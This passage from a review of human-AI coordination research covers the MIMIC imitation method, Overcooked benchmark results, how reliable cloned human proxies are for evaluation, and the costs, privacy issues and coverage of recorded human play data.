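A designer may want a partner that imitates a particular kind of person, such as a cook who passes onions over the counter. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) presents MIMIC, an imitation method that accepts such requests in words. A model that interprets images takes eight recordings at a time and writes a short description of how each one differs from the others. The imitator then learns to predict actions from the current situation and the description. During play, another network generates new descriptions from recent events at regular intervals, and the designer can supply the first one.

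The descriptions address the averaged-player problem because two people who act differently in the same situation can have different descriptions. In a task where a robot arm aligns a box, MIMIC succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 66 percent for the same kind of imitator without descriptions. With settings chosen for variety, MIMIC succeeded in 72 percent and behaved more diversely than the plain imitator. When the researchers requested specific behaviors, GPT-4o rated how well MIMIC's behavior matched the requests at about 4 out of 5, but its judgment wasn't independent because it had also written the descriptions.

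In Overcooked, the imitator scored 152 with a human proxy in Cramped Room, compared with 116 for the plain imitator with the same proxy. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 228 and 216. These tests used the imitator as a teammate, so they don't show whether a cooperator would learn more by training with it. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the imitator plays more like a person, since it could improve by making fewer mistakes than people do.

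### How well proxies predict results with people

Cloned players also serve as human proxies in tests, often without a human study to check them. Four studies that report both kinds of result give a mixed picture:

| Study | With proxies | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained cooperator well ahead of self-play | Ahead in three kitchens, about level in two |
| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious co-play ahead of cloning play | Same order |
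| Liang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | Steered generator finished no higher than cloning play | 91 points against 54 |
| Kang and colleagues | State blocking first in all five kitchens | First in all five kitchens |

Proxies reveal large differences between methods, such as the weakness of plain self-play, but are less reliable for ranking good methods against each other, as the ZSC-Eval rankings also showed.

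Methods that train with clones have an unfair advantage in these tests. The training clone and the proxy are usually trained on two halves of the same recordings, with the same features and network design, so they tend to share mistakes. A cooperator can learn to exploit these mistakes, which helps it with the proxy but not with people, who don't make them. For this reason, Liang and colleagues did not judge clone-trained agents by their scores with a proxy.

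The proxies also depend on choices that readers rarely see. Carroll and colleagues trained five candidates for each role and picked a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone. They had already discarded games in which a pair scored below roughly what one person could score alone. This removed people who had given up, but probably some beginners too.

Proxies also differ from people in that they don't learn. Carroll and colleagues saw people work out an agent's fixed route and step aside for it, which no proxy would do. They suggest that this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than in simulation. The effect may have limits, though. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 episodes in Cramped Room. The 18 pairs of people improved steadily, while 23 people who each played with a fixed self-play agent showed no significant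 change. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and offer the result only as a demonstration of their software for online experiments, but it suggests that much of the improvement in human teams comes from both sides adapting.

Recordings of two people playing together show how they adjust to each other, but a clone that looks only at the current situation can't reproduce this. People may also treat an artificial partner differently from a human one. Carroll and colleagues propose recording people as they play with the current cooperator, retraining the clone on those games and repeating the process. This would make the clone behave more like the people the cooperator will meet, but every round would require a new human study.

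### Cost, privacy and coverage

Cost is a weak argument for human-free training in Overcooked, though supporters often start with it, because a team that can afford to test its agent with people can afford to record some first. Strouse and colleagues' 114 participants earned an average of $10.74 each for a 31-minute session, or over $1,200 in total. At the same hourly rate, the 76 games that Carroll and colleagues kept would cost about $160 in pay, if each took two people three minutes.

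The argument for avoiding human data is stronger outside games. Recording people with a household robot takes time and equipment, may put them at risk if the robot is half-trained, and captures what they do at home. Any change in the task could require new recordings, while simulated partners need only more computation. Strouse and colleagues mention both privacy and expense as reasons to avoid human data.

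Simulation can also cover people who never appear in recordings. Of Liang and colleagues' test participants, 83 percent were 37 or younger, and all came from one recruitment website. A clone trained on such a group's play would provide little information about how an older person or a child plays. Simulated partners can include slow, clumsy and stubborn players in any numbers the designer chooses. HSP, CoMeDi, GOAT and state blocking were all trained without recordings of human play and scored well with people. Training across many kitchens did too, though E3T outscored it.

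The best argument for using human data is that a designer doesn't have to guess which unusual behavior matters. Strouse and colleagues found that people spend much of an episode standing still, which self-play agents rarely encounter in training. Fictitious co-play covers this behavior partly by accident, because its training partners include untrained checkpoints. Recordings of human play show where and how often people pause, their other habits, and their mix of skill levels, as long as nobody filters out the weak players.

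Recordings of human play matter more if people care about something other than the score. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that when a task's reward poorly matches how people approach it, any method without human data may produce poor partners. Yu and colleagues had to randomize rewards to get agents that insist on tomatoes in a cooking game. If people play that way, a few recorded games could reveal it.
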